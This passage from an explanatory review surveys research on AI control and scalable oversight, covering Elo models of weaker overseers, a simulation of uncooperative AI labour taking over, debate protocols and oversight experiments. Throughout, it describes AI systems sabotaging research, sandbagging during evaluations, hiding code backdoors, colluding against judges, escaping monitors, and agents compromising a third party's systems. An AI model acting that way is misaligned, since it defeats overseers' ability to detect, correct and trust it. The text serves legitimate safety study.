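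Commenters disputed Harris's window. One preferred a ratio of three or four to one and thought the window was larger than Harris allowed, because a company can make it very hard for an AI to run unmonitored copies of itself, and an AI without that freedom has little chance to develop long-term plans. Another said the window opens earlier, because well before an AI can take over, it could hold back on alignment research or steer it in the wrong direction, and catching that would make later models safer. A third expected control to outlast alignment if alignment turns out to be difficult, because alignment researchers would have to contend with the training process itself, while control researchers would only have to deal with the resulting model.

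The commenter who said that the window opens earlier has the stronger argument, at least about what control is for. Harris starts the window when AI systems become able to take over, but they could do lasting damage by sabotaging research long before then. How much this widens the window depends on whether reviewers can tell sabotaged research from honest failure.

The practical disagreement is also smaller than a ratio of eight to one suggests. Harris estimates that established organisations employ about 750 technical safety researchers, with around 40 working on control and 180 on alignment, a ratio of 4.5 to one. Harris would reach eight to one by moving people into alignment from other fields, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), which would put 320 people on alignment if control kept its 40. Shlegeris's 20% would put about 150 of the 750 on control. Mark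 Xu goes further in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, where he tells alignment researchers there is roughly a 45% chance they would do more good by switching.

The ratio also depends on who does the work. AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their models behave, so an outsider may add more by working on something the companies neglect. Harris agreed, and calculated that if companies and outsiders produced equal amounts of work, and companies favoured alignment by 16 to 1, outsiders should favour it by only about 5 to 1.

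### Safety that nobody can measure

Leike raises a different objection in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* He supports using control as an extra layer of safety, since having a weaker model flag suspicious behaviour takes few resources and has almost no downside. But he doubts that control should be used as permission to run models that developers don't trust, because nobody can say how much safety control adds.

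The difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. To measure the strength of its safeguards, a company must know how well the model could attack them if it tried its hardest. Leike grants that testers needn't make the model do its best, as long as they can predict how good its best would be. They can also set up exercises where it is obvious whether an attack succeeded. But this works much less well for research sabotage, where success is a matter of judgement. If testers overlook a strategy, or the model doesn't try its hardest, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

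One reply is to give the attacking side in the test advantages that a real model would not have. If the safeguards still hold, the company has some margin for error. That margin helps when testers underestimate abilities they know about, but it helps less with strategies that never occur to them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris already allow for this problem by assuming that the real risk is much higher than the measured risk. But the correction is a guess, and it would have to grow as models pull further ahead of their testers.

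Leike has since become more optimistic, though mostly about alignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, he lists control among the areas where researchers can now measure progress by having AI systems search automatically for weaknesses. Such a search can show that one set of safeguards is better than another without showing that either is good enough, so his earlier objection still applies.

Leike's own plan also depends on a period much like the control window. He thinks people need to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He expects them to succeed because they can still understand the work of a human-level researcher. Control's defenders hope to use AI of about the same ability for the same purpose, but with safeguards in case it lacks the good intentions Leike would rely on.

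Neither approach has been shown to work beyond that level. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Reed's (2026) summary, Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. So the uncertainty that Leike identifies in control also applies to alignment, its main alternative.

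### Accidents that never happen

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspects that successful control could do harm. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), which he offers as a guess rather than an airtight argument, he argues that the world is already good at resisting takeovers. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, would be hard. Most takeover attempts that control would stop would therefore have failed anyway, but only after causing enough damage to frighten people into taking misalignment seriously. If control stops them inside the company, the public may hear only that the safety systems worked as designed.

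He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the flood that comes every fifty. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He adds that aviation became safe because fatal accidents forced governments to regulate problems that people in the industry already knew about.

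Greenblatt took the concern seriously but doubted that control does more harm than good. He asked Kulveit which accidents would provoke a strong response, carry little enough risk to be worth having, and be prevented by control. The clearest candidate he could think of was a weak AI that escapes and causes obvious damage, with less than a 1% chance of coming close to a takeover. He thought this unlikely, because an AI capable of escaping would probably avoid attention until it had a good chance of winning. Other dangers, such as sabotaged research, would never become visible outside the company, so only the company could catch them.

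If the remaining risk from AI is 20% and an accident has a 1% chance of turning into a takeover, the accident improves humanity's chances only if the public reaction cuts the remaining risk below about 19%. That seems a modest requirement. If the accident has a 10% chance of turning into a takeover, the reaction must cut the remaining risk below about 11%. Neither calculation counts the people the accident itself would hurt. Kulveit's argument therefore works best for weak systems, which also need control least.

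Kulveit replied that he distrusts arguments that list possible failures one by one. He expects incidents to range fairly smoothly from trivial to catastrophic, and thinks that even a clever AI would make mistakes when trying to hide. He also asked whether any company would really shut down a model after catching it in sabotage. He has a point, because part of the case for control is that catching an AI in the act would change what people do. OpenAI disclosed the incident in which its agents compromised a third party's systems, and paused some of its training, which was more openness than Kulveit predicted but much less than a shutdown.

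Kulveit says he is not asking anyone to cause accidents deliberately. One commenter accepted that but took him to be arguing against preventing accidents, and objected to leaving today's houses unprotected because of where people might build tomorrow. Kulveit's concern suggests a remedy that keeps control in place. If companies had to report the attempts they stopped, in enough detail for outsiders to judge them, the public could get the warning without the damage.

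### The chief executive at one fiftieth speed

Kulveit and Greenblatt assume that people in the company can act on what they learn. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, doubts that they could keep up. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he imagines a rapidly growing company that runs 50 times as fast as its human chief executive. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through ten 40-hour weeks. If the executive takes an hour to consider a question, the staff wait more than one such week for the answer.

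Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the comparison quite persuasive. As he retells it in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff mean well, but they can't wait for an executive who is so slow and so often absent. They develop procedures for bypassing the executive and gradually take over the decisions. This doesn't require anyone to scheme, so it would be a problem even with aligned AI.

Aguirre is writing about superintelligence, which control's defenders say they can't contain. But speed becomes a problem before AI reaches that level. At the 16-fold speed in Shlegeris's scenario, the staff's eight hours of sleep are 128 hours for the AI, or more than three 40-hour working weeks.

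Aguirre also sets a higher standard for control than Greenblatt and Shlegeris do. He says people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Preventing a catastrophe requires less, because trusted models can monitor an AI at machine speed and a company can switch it off at night. But running the AI for only eight hours a day would cut its output by two thirds, and Aguirre expects competition to make companies unwilling to accept such a loss. He thinks people might in theory build a controllable superintelligence by expanding formally verified systems slowly and with extreme care, but that this would require an almost complete reversal of how companies now work.

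### Whether the time gained also speeds up capabilities

A company that can safely run an AI it doesn't trust will want to use it for more than alignment. Several commenters on Wentworth's essay argued that companies would use controlled AI at least as much to build stronger AI as for alignment research, which would end the control window sooner. One added that if scheming made early AI useless for research, solving that problem would give companies a stronger reason to build smarter systems. Shlegeris answered that this is a general argument against anything that gives developers more options, but added that this doesn't make it wrong. It applies equally to most alignment plans that don't include a pause.

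Suppose that at today's pace of human research, uncontrollable AI is 10 years away and a way to align it is 30 years away. Without AI help, alignment arrives 20 years too late. If controlled AI speeds up both kinds of research tenfold, uncontrollable AI is one year away and alignment is three years away. Alignment still arrives too late, but a developer could now fix this by delaying stronger AI for two years instead of 20. So speeding up both kinds of research equally can still be valuable, provided that the developer is willing to wait.

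Slop makes it unlikely that AI would speed up capabilities and alignment equally. Progress in capabilities is comparatively easy to score, while some of the hardest parts of alignment are among the fuzzy tasks that Leike's team has struggled to supervise. If AI sped up capabilities tenfold but alignment only fourfold, alignment would take seven and a half years, and the developer would have to wait six and a half. A two-year wait fits within the lead of one to three years that Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed at, but a wait of six and a half years would be possible only if rivals held back too.

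## Mathematical models of weaker overseers and stronger systems

A developer deciding how long it can safely wait needs some idea of how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means methods that help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system's work. The paper models it as a game in which a stronger opponent tries to get past a weaker overseer.

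### What a 400-point gap means

Engels and colleagues measure ability with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it wins 1/(1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%, and at 800 points behind it wins 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. The 400-point scale and the base of 10 are conventions from chess.

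For general ability, they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

A model's general rating doesn't directly show how good it is at overseeing or at evading oversight, so each model also gets a rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues expect these ratings, plotted against general ability, to follow a line with a flat stretch at each end. At the low end, a little more general ability makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still can't play chess. Past some threshold, skill rises with general ability. Eventually it may stop rising, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The researchers tested this with a simple counting game that has a known winning strategy, and found all three stretches.

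On the sloping stretch, what matters is how many points of skill each side gains per point of general ability. Suppose that the two roles are equally hard at some starting level, and that the overseer is now *g* points above that level while its opponent is a further *gap* points ahead. Then:

overseer's deficit in the game = (opponent's slope × *gap*) − (overseer's slope − opponent's slope) × *g*

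The opponent's slope determines how much damage the gap does. The difference between the slopes determines whether the same gap becomes more or less dangerous as both sides improve. With a constant gap of 400 points and some invented slopes:

| Overseer's slope | Opponent's slope | Overseer's chance at the starting level | Its chance once both sides have gained 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
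| 1 | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 3% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 91% |

A developer could keep the capability gap between overseers and the systems they check constant and still lose control, if AI systems improve faster at evading oversight than at providing it. If skill at evasion stops improving past some level of capability, as skill at noughts and crosses does, control might keep working however capable systems become. But if only skill at oversight levels off, using stronger trusted models will eventually stop helping.

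### Four games

In early 2025, Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games, using up to 14 language models. In Mafia, one of six players secretly eliminates the others, who try to work out who it is. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer decides whether another model has hidden a flaw in a program. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

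| Game | Whose skill rose faster with general ability | Overseer's chance of success at a gap of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | The overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | The overseer's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The opponent's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer's | 9.4% |

These figures already include any benefit from dividing the gap into smaller steps. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the overseer has therefore learned almost nothing from the debaters' arguments.

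In Wargames, the escaping AI's skill hardly depended on its general ability, so a wide gap in ability should do little harm. The overseer's low success rate probably means that the rules favoured the escaping AI. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no better hidden, so the steep slope may exaggerate how quickly models learn to deceive.

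All four figures are also extrapolations, because the widest gap the study could test was 274 points, between models with general ratings of 1103 and 1377. The results are better evidence that the design of an oversight task matters than that any particular success rate applies at a gap of 400 points.

### Overseeing in a chain

A weak overseer need not face the strongest model directly. It could oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has *n* steps:

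chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((*gap*/*n* − *advantage*) / 400))]^*n*

Here *advantage* is the number of points by which the game favours the overseer when both sides have the same general ability.

| Steps | Gap of 400, no advantage | Gap of 400, advantage of 400 | Gap of 1,200, advantage of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 44% | 19% |
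| 12 | under 0.1% | 25% | 14% |

Unless the overseer has an advantage, even a tiny step succeeds at most half the time, so a chain of steps soon fails. If the overseer does have one, short steps are fairly safe, and a chain of them can achieve much more than a single jump. But dividing the chain into more, shorter steps eventually makes it more likely to fail overall. Wider gaps need more steps, and in this example even the best chain across 1,200 points succeeds less than a fifth of the time.

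In the researchers' own games, the best number of steps generally rose with the gap, except in Backdoor Code, where two steps were best over a limited range of gaps and one step was best beyond that range. A summary by the same researchers, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that the chance of success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where guessing keeps it near 50%.

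The chain also requires much more than control, because the model overseen at each step becomes the trusted overseer for the next. Somebody would have to align each model in the chain, or at least find a way to verify that it was aligned.

### Repeated attempts

A company needs oversight to work every time. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring how long control lasts by its half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. If each contest carries a risk *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* contests is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

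| Risk per contest | Half-life with one contest a month | Half-life with one contest a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 6.6 weeks |
| 1% | 5.7 years | 16 months |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 13 years |

To have a 95% chance of getting through a year of monthly contests, a company would need to keep the risk of losing each one below about 0.4%. Under the Elo formula, the overseer would have to be rated about 950 points above its opponent in the game. An overseer that is less generally able than its opponent could have that lead only if the rules strongly favoured it. Developers can arrange this to some extent because they decide what the AI can see and do.

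The half-life formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk would rise if the system were improving faster than the overseer. Suppose an overseer starts 800 points ahead in the game, with a monthly risk of 1%. If it keeps that lead, the half-life is nearly six years. If the lead shrinks by 100 points a month, its chance of still being in control is 81% after five months, 52% after seven and 34% after eight. The rate of 100 points a month is invented, but the example shows why a good safety record in the first few months would be weak evidence about the next few.

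### A race between monitoring and evasion

In an AI company, each contest would affect later players, because AI systems help to build both their successors and the tools for monitoring them. The Elo model leaves out this feedback, which David Johnston modelled in 2026 for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

The model covers the labour that goes into building the next generation of AI. Some AI labour is cooperative, meaning it helps make future systems easier to oversee and correct. The rest is uncooperative, and makes future systems harder to oversee and more likely to produce successors like themselves. Johnston counts tasks rather than models, so a single model can do both kinds of work. Human labour stays constant, so it matters less as AI labour grows.

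Four processes compete:

- **Leakage.** People and cooperative AI systems accidentally produce some uncooperative AI.
- **Self-propagation.** Uncooperative AI produces more of itself.
- **Detection and repair.** People and cooperative AI find misbehaviour and fix it.
- **Evasion.** Misbehaviour becomes harder to find, partly because uncooperative AI works on hiding it and partly because larger and more complicated systems fail in new ways.

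Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *c* the cooperative share, and *h* the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Let *l* be the rate of leakage, *k* the rate at which uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and *f* the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. If leakage is the same for people and AI, the main equations are:

new uncooperative work = (1 − *f*) × (*l* × (*c* + *h*) + *k* × *u*)

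change in *u* = 1.75 × (new uncooperative work / all new work − *u*)

*f* = fixed problems / (fixed problems + known but unfixed problems + hidden problems)

The 1.75 represents how quickly new models replace old ones. The equations measure change against the growth of AI labour rather than calendar time, so if AI progress doubles in speed, everything in the model happens in half the time but the outcome is the same. This result would not hold for safety work that can only go at human speed.

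### When uncooperative work takes over

In Johnston's central estimate, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative today and monitoring catches half of it. Leakage is 6.2%, and uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does. If policy does not change, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there.

The uncooperative share stops changing at 25% because new work is then uncooperative in the same proportion. With 75% of AI labour cooperative, 25% uncooperative and human labour negligible, leakage and self-propagation together produce 0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.297 units of new uncooperative work. Fixes remove about 19% of that, leaving 0.240. Some fixes simply discard the bad work, so all new work comes to 0.961 units rather than 1, and 0.240/0.961 is 25%.

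This balance is fragile. Solving the equations with only the leakage rate changed gives a long-run uncooperative share of just under 10% at 3% leakage and 32% at 7%. At about 8%, the share keeps rising until the takeover is complete. As uncooperative work grows, less cooperative labour is left to improve monitoring and more labour goes into evasion, so developers fix a smaller fraction of the misbehaviour and more of it survives to reproduce. The model has no leakage in the other direction, so once repair becomes too weak, the loss of control is permanent.

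Johnston doesn't trust the model's details once the uncooperative share is large, because uncooperative AI systems might fight back openly and developers might stop building. The model therefore counts any share above 10% as high risk. When uncertain values are drawn from wide ranges, the share stays below 10% in 35% of simulated futures. Letting leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time lowers that figure to between 20% and 29%, because a brief bad period can do damage that a brief good period doesn't undo.

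On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% when AI contributes ten times as much as people do to building AI. If AI labour doubles every five months, that happens roughly 1.4 years after AI and people contribute equally. Among simulations in which the share ends above 20%, the median path crosses 20% at about the same point, and the fastest quarter cross it within five months of equal contribution. Johnston sees a handoff as a long period in which oversight keeps up or falls behind, with no single moment at which the handoff succeeds or fails.

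Investing about three times as much in monitoring would bring the share on the central path below 10%. Fixing known problems six times as fast would also do this, but faster repair alone can't get the share much below 8%, because it doesn't help with problems that nobody has found.

The model's weakest part is its measurement of self-propagation. Johnston treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it could reproduce itself. Very little of it can now, but Johnston expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the long-run uncooperative share is about 1.5% rather than 25%. Because plausible inputs can produce 1.5%, 25% or complete takeover, the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen. It also leaves out an important benefit of control, that it can limit the harm from misbehaviour nobody has noticed.

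### What old models can reveal

Developers can observe how much misbehaviour they catch, but not how much they miss. If an audit flags 2.5% of a model's tasks, the true rate might be 3% or 30%. Johnston suggests keeping the old model unchanged and testing it again with each new generation of auditing tools. Later audits of the same model might flag 3.5%, then 4.6%, then 4.9% and 5%. If the figure levels off at 5%, the original audit caught about half of the misbehaviour. Repeating this for successive models would show whether monitoring was catching a growing or shrinking share of misbehaviour.

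Anthropic's published reports on its models contain some evidence of this kind. When the company scored the same model with newer versions of its audit, the measured misbehaviour tended to go up. This suggests the earlier audits missed some misbehaviour, though Anthropic also changed the AI model that did the scoring. The scores run from 1 to 10, so they can't be converted into the percentage of misbehaviour missed.

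The method works only in hindsight, and a levelling-off could also mean that auditing tools had stopped improving. It requires companies to keep the necessary material. EleutherAI's plain-language guide, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, recommends archiving model weights, records of each model's work and testing tools.

The rate of detected misbehaviour gives a quicker but less reliable warning. In the simulations, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if this rate is no higher than today's once AI and people contribute equally, and falls to 29% if it is higher. A sudden increase in uncooperative work is usually detected, because AI needs time to develop new ways of hiding it. A gradual increase is easier to miss, and every good path in the simulations looks almost identical to a bad one, so a low rate of detected misbehaviour doesn't prove that a company is safe.

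### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theory of debate is more hopeful about large gaps between overseer and system. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could judge questions far beyond their ability by having two powerful AI systems argue about them. One AI breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other challenges one of these, and they continue until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. In a debate about a large program, for example, the final question might be which version of a software library a company has installed, which the judge can check without understanding the program.

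If each claim divides into ten smaller ones and the debate runs for six rounds, the full argument contains a million small claims, but the judge examines only one. This works if the honest debater can find the flaw, but sometimes it can't, even when both debaters know that there is one. Similarly, a quick test can prove that a very large number has factors without revealing them.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules to deal with this. The second debater estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater then has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, the first debater can't do this reliably and gains little from the false argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average without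 using vastly more computing power than its opponent. The computing power needed grows about eightfold with each smaller claim added per round, so the number of claims has to stay small.

The proof that honest arguments can also win requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts do not overturn the whole. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after an error was found in the main theorem. If the only available argument is unstable, the judge will reject it even if it is true, so the method remains safe but is no longer useful.

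*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. Suppose an AI argues that most of 99 papers support a claim, and says that 66 do. If fewer than half do, the AI must have misreported at least 17 of those 66, so an opponent that checks one of them at random has at least a 26% chance of exposing a false report. If the AI says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false report could create the majority, and a random check would have a 2% chance of finding it. The opponent can object to such a delicate argument, and the AI that made it loses.

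They measure this delicacy with a number ρ (rho), which is about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 for the 50. If the debate has *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least:

1 / ρ^*d*

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and repeating it about 290 times would raise that chance to 99%. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, whereas checking everything would take 99^3, or 970,299, judgements. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every individual question. The 2025 theorem covers only the average over many questions, and its honest estimator needs a strategy tailored to its opponent.

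However, the number of human judgements is still large and grows fourfold with each extra round. It grows much faster if the argument is a chain of essential steps. With 20 such steps at each level, ρ is 20, and three rounds give a 1 in 8,000 chance of catching a lie. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions and using their answers.

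This limits what debate could do for the problem that worries Wentworth. Evidence from many independent experiments is often stable, but an argument that a training method will keep a superintelligence friendly may depend on a long series of assumptions and could fail if any one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts of such arguments, leaving debate for the rest, but this helps only with assumptions that somebody can state mathematically.

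### Honesty, collusion and independence

The three approaches rely on different things going right:

| Approach | What must be honest or reliable | Collusion | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engels and colleagues | The overseer tries its best | The overseer never helps its opponent, and debaters never help each other | Risks are independent, and the half-life assumes that they stay constant |
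| EleutherAI | Most AI labour is cooperative at the start | Uncooperative work benefits from a shared stock of evasion methods | Misbehaviour builds up gradually, with no single decisive attempt |
| Theory of debate | The judge answers the final small question correctly | One debater's gain is always the other's loss | Developers can repeat a debate before relying on the answer |

Collusion would do the most damage to debate. The proofs assume that each debater wants to win, but two copies of a scheming model might prefer that the judge accept a false answer. Real judges also make predictable mistakes, which a debater could learn to exploit. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) adds that debate as a training method depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, which may not hold for every judge or subject.

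Dung and Mai are mainly concerned with whether safety methods fail independently. If a company has ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, and disaster requires all ten to fail, the risk of disaster is one in ten billion when the failures are independent. If all ten fail under the same conditions, the risk is 10%. Ten monitors built from the same model may be much closer to the second case. In a chain of overseers, where every step has to succeed, shared causes of failure can help. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success have a 35% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, but a 90% chance if they succeed or fail together.

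In training, a 1 in 64 chance of catching each lie may be enough, because developers can run many debates and reward honesty over time. It is far too low for a single irreversible decision that would let an AI escape. The company would have to finish the hundreds of debates before acting, and a less patient rival might not wait.

None of these mathematical models solves the elicitation problem that Leike raised, because none can show whether a real AI system is trying its hardest. If a scheming system is 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer but plays at the overseer's level during tests, the overseer will win half of the tests but only about 9% of the real contests, when the system plays at full strength.

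## Experiments on people and weak models checking stronger ones

The Elo formula predicts how often a weaker overseer wins, but not how well real people check work they couldn't have done themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again. They knew the AI was usually right but not always. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

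On their own, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After questioning the AI, they were right 71% of the time. If they had always accepted its answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

### When checking does worse than trusting

Each person saw one question that the AI had got wrong, which makes 192 in all, and they answered 72 of these correctly, or 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must also have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly, so they ended up rejecting about 18% of the AI's right answers. If an AI is right a share *a* of the time, a checker improves on it only if:

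share of wrong answers caught / share of right answers rejected > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For an AI that is right 75% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 3, and here it was about 2. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, it has to exceed 19. So if the aim is to get the right answer as often as possible, a checker whose skill stays the same will start to do harm as the AI improves.

For control, the share of bad work caught matters most, because accepting harmful work could be disastrous, while rejecting harmless work wastes time. Even the 38% overstates how often people caught the AI's mistakes, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite getting it wrong earlier. In just 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, people caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them.

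More time and money didn't help much. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each. GPT-4 supplied answers with its reasoning, and its answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got an AI-written list of points to look into. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten other people researched the questions with no AI help and also averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Seeing the AI's answer may hold good checkers back, but ten people are too few to show that it does.

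The freelancers also became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Bonuses for correct answers did not remove this effect. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any one of the AI's claims took that as support for its conclusion.

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had been more encouraging, because people working with an AI did better than people or the AI did alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people did worse if they talked to the AI for more than one turn. Many may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest, which helps only while people know things that the AI doesn't.

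An AI's explanation doesn't necessarily help people judge its answers either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The study was small, so the difference could be chance. The students were also capable enough that the gap in ability between them and the AI was probably modest.

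None of these participants were specialists, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023. A company's staff would know their field much better, but they would also face a much stronger AI.

### Weak models checking a saboteur

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used weaker AI models as the checkers instead of people, and the model being checked really was working against them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal fix for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every fix, and their scores helped decide which one to use.

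| Choice of fix | Sabotaged fixes accepted | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the thorough one | 55% | 29% |
| With oversight, aiming for 25% sabotage | 21% | 19.7% |
| With oversight, aiming for 5% sabotage | 5% | 14.3% |
| Always the minimal one | 0% | 12% |

The weak models restrained the stronger one, but mostly by rejecting its best work. Thorough fixes solved 17 percentage points more problems than minimal ones, but with sabotage held to 5%, that gain shrank to 2.3 points. This is a bad tradeoff for a company that wants transformatively useful work from an AI it can't trust.

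The result also depended on the system learning after each choice whether the fix had really been sabotaged, which companies rarely know. The system used this information to become stricter or more lenient. Overman and Bayati say that their method limits how often bad outcomes happen over the long run, and is less suitable for preventing an extremely rare catastrophe. Part of the overseers' disadvantage came from seeing only four of the project's files each, so better access might have made the tradeoff less severe.

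### Why stronger authors are harder to check

An author's mistakes become harder to spot as the author improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every author had made at least one mistake, so the gap can't be explained alone by strong authors failing only on the hardest problems.

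When weak models write solutions, they often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model tends to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it, so the whole solution looks sound. Better checkers helped on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard maths problems their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a strong model wrote the solution, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a model with seven billion parameters.

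Training can make this worse. Zhu and colleagues followed one model, Tulu 3.1, through the stages of its training. They looked at wrong answers that had fooled an AI checker shown only the answer, and measured how often the model's explanation revealed the mistake. The rate fell from 72% to 60% after the stage that trains a model to produce responses people prefer. Wentworth blames this mechanism for slop, though Zhu and colleagues observed it in a very small model doing school arithmetic.

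### A second AI as critic

If the judge can't see a mistake, another strong AI could point it out. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a large set of experiments in which weak AI judges watched stronger models debate. Judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But when judges could read everything the debaters could, they did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered the question directly.

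Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which a critic does help. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the solution. The researchers compared this with a judge who heard only the author defend its work. They also measured how many problems each model could solve alone, so the size of the gap is known. Treating each problem as an opponent with a fixed Elo rating turns these solve rates into points:

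gap = 400 × log10(odds that the author solves a problem / odds that the judge does)

| Author and critic | Judge | Solved alone by each | Gap in Elo points | Judge's gain from the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | about 430 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | about 230 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | about 95 | −0.2 |
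| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | about 70 | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | about 65 | 1.4 |

The gains are in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to judging right and wrong solutions. (The Elo gaps apply only to these problems, so they don't match the general ratings that Engels and colleagues used.)

Two of the largest gains came at the widest gaps, both on the logic puzzles. The puzzles are hard to solve, but a judge who hears a specific objection can check it against the puzzle. So a wide gap in solving ability need not prevent oversight if objections are easy to test.

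In the two pairs where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Those judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In a sample of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the other three pairs, most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added almost nothing. Five pairs are too few to confirm this explanation of why some critics didn't help, and none of the critics was trying to mislead the judge.

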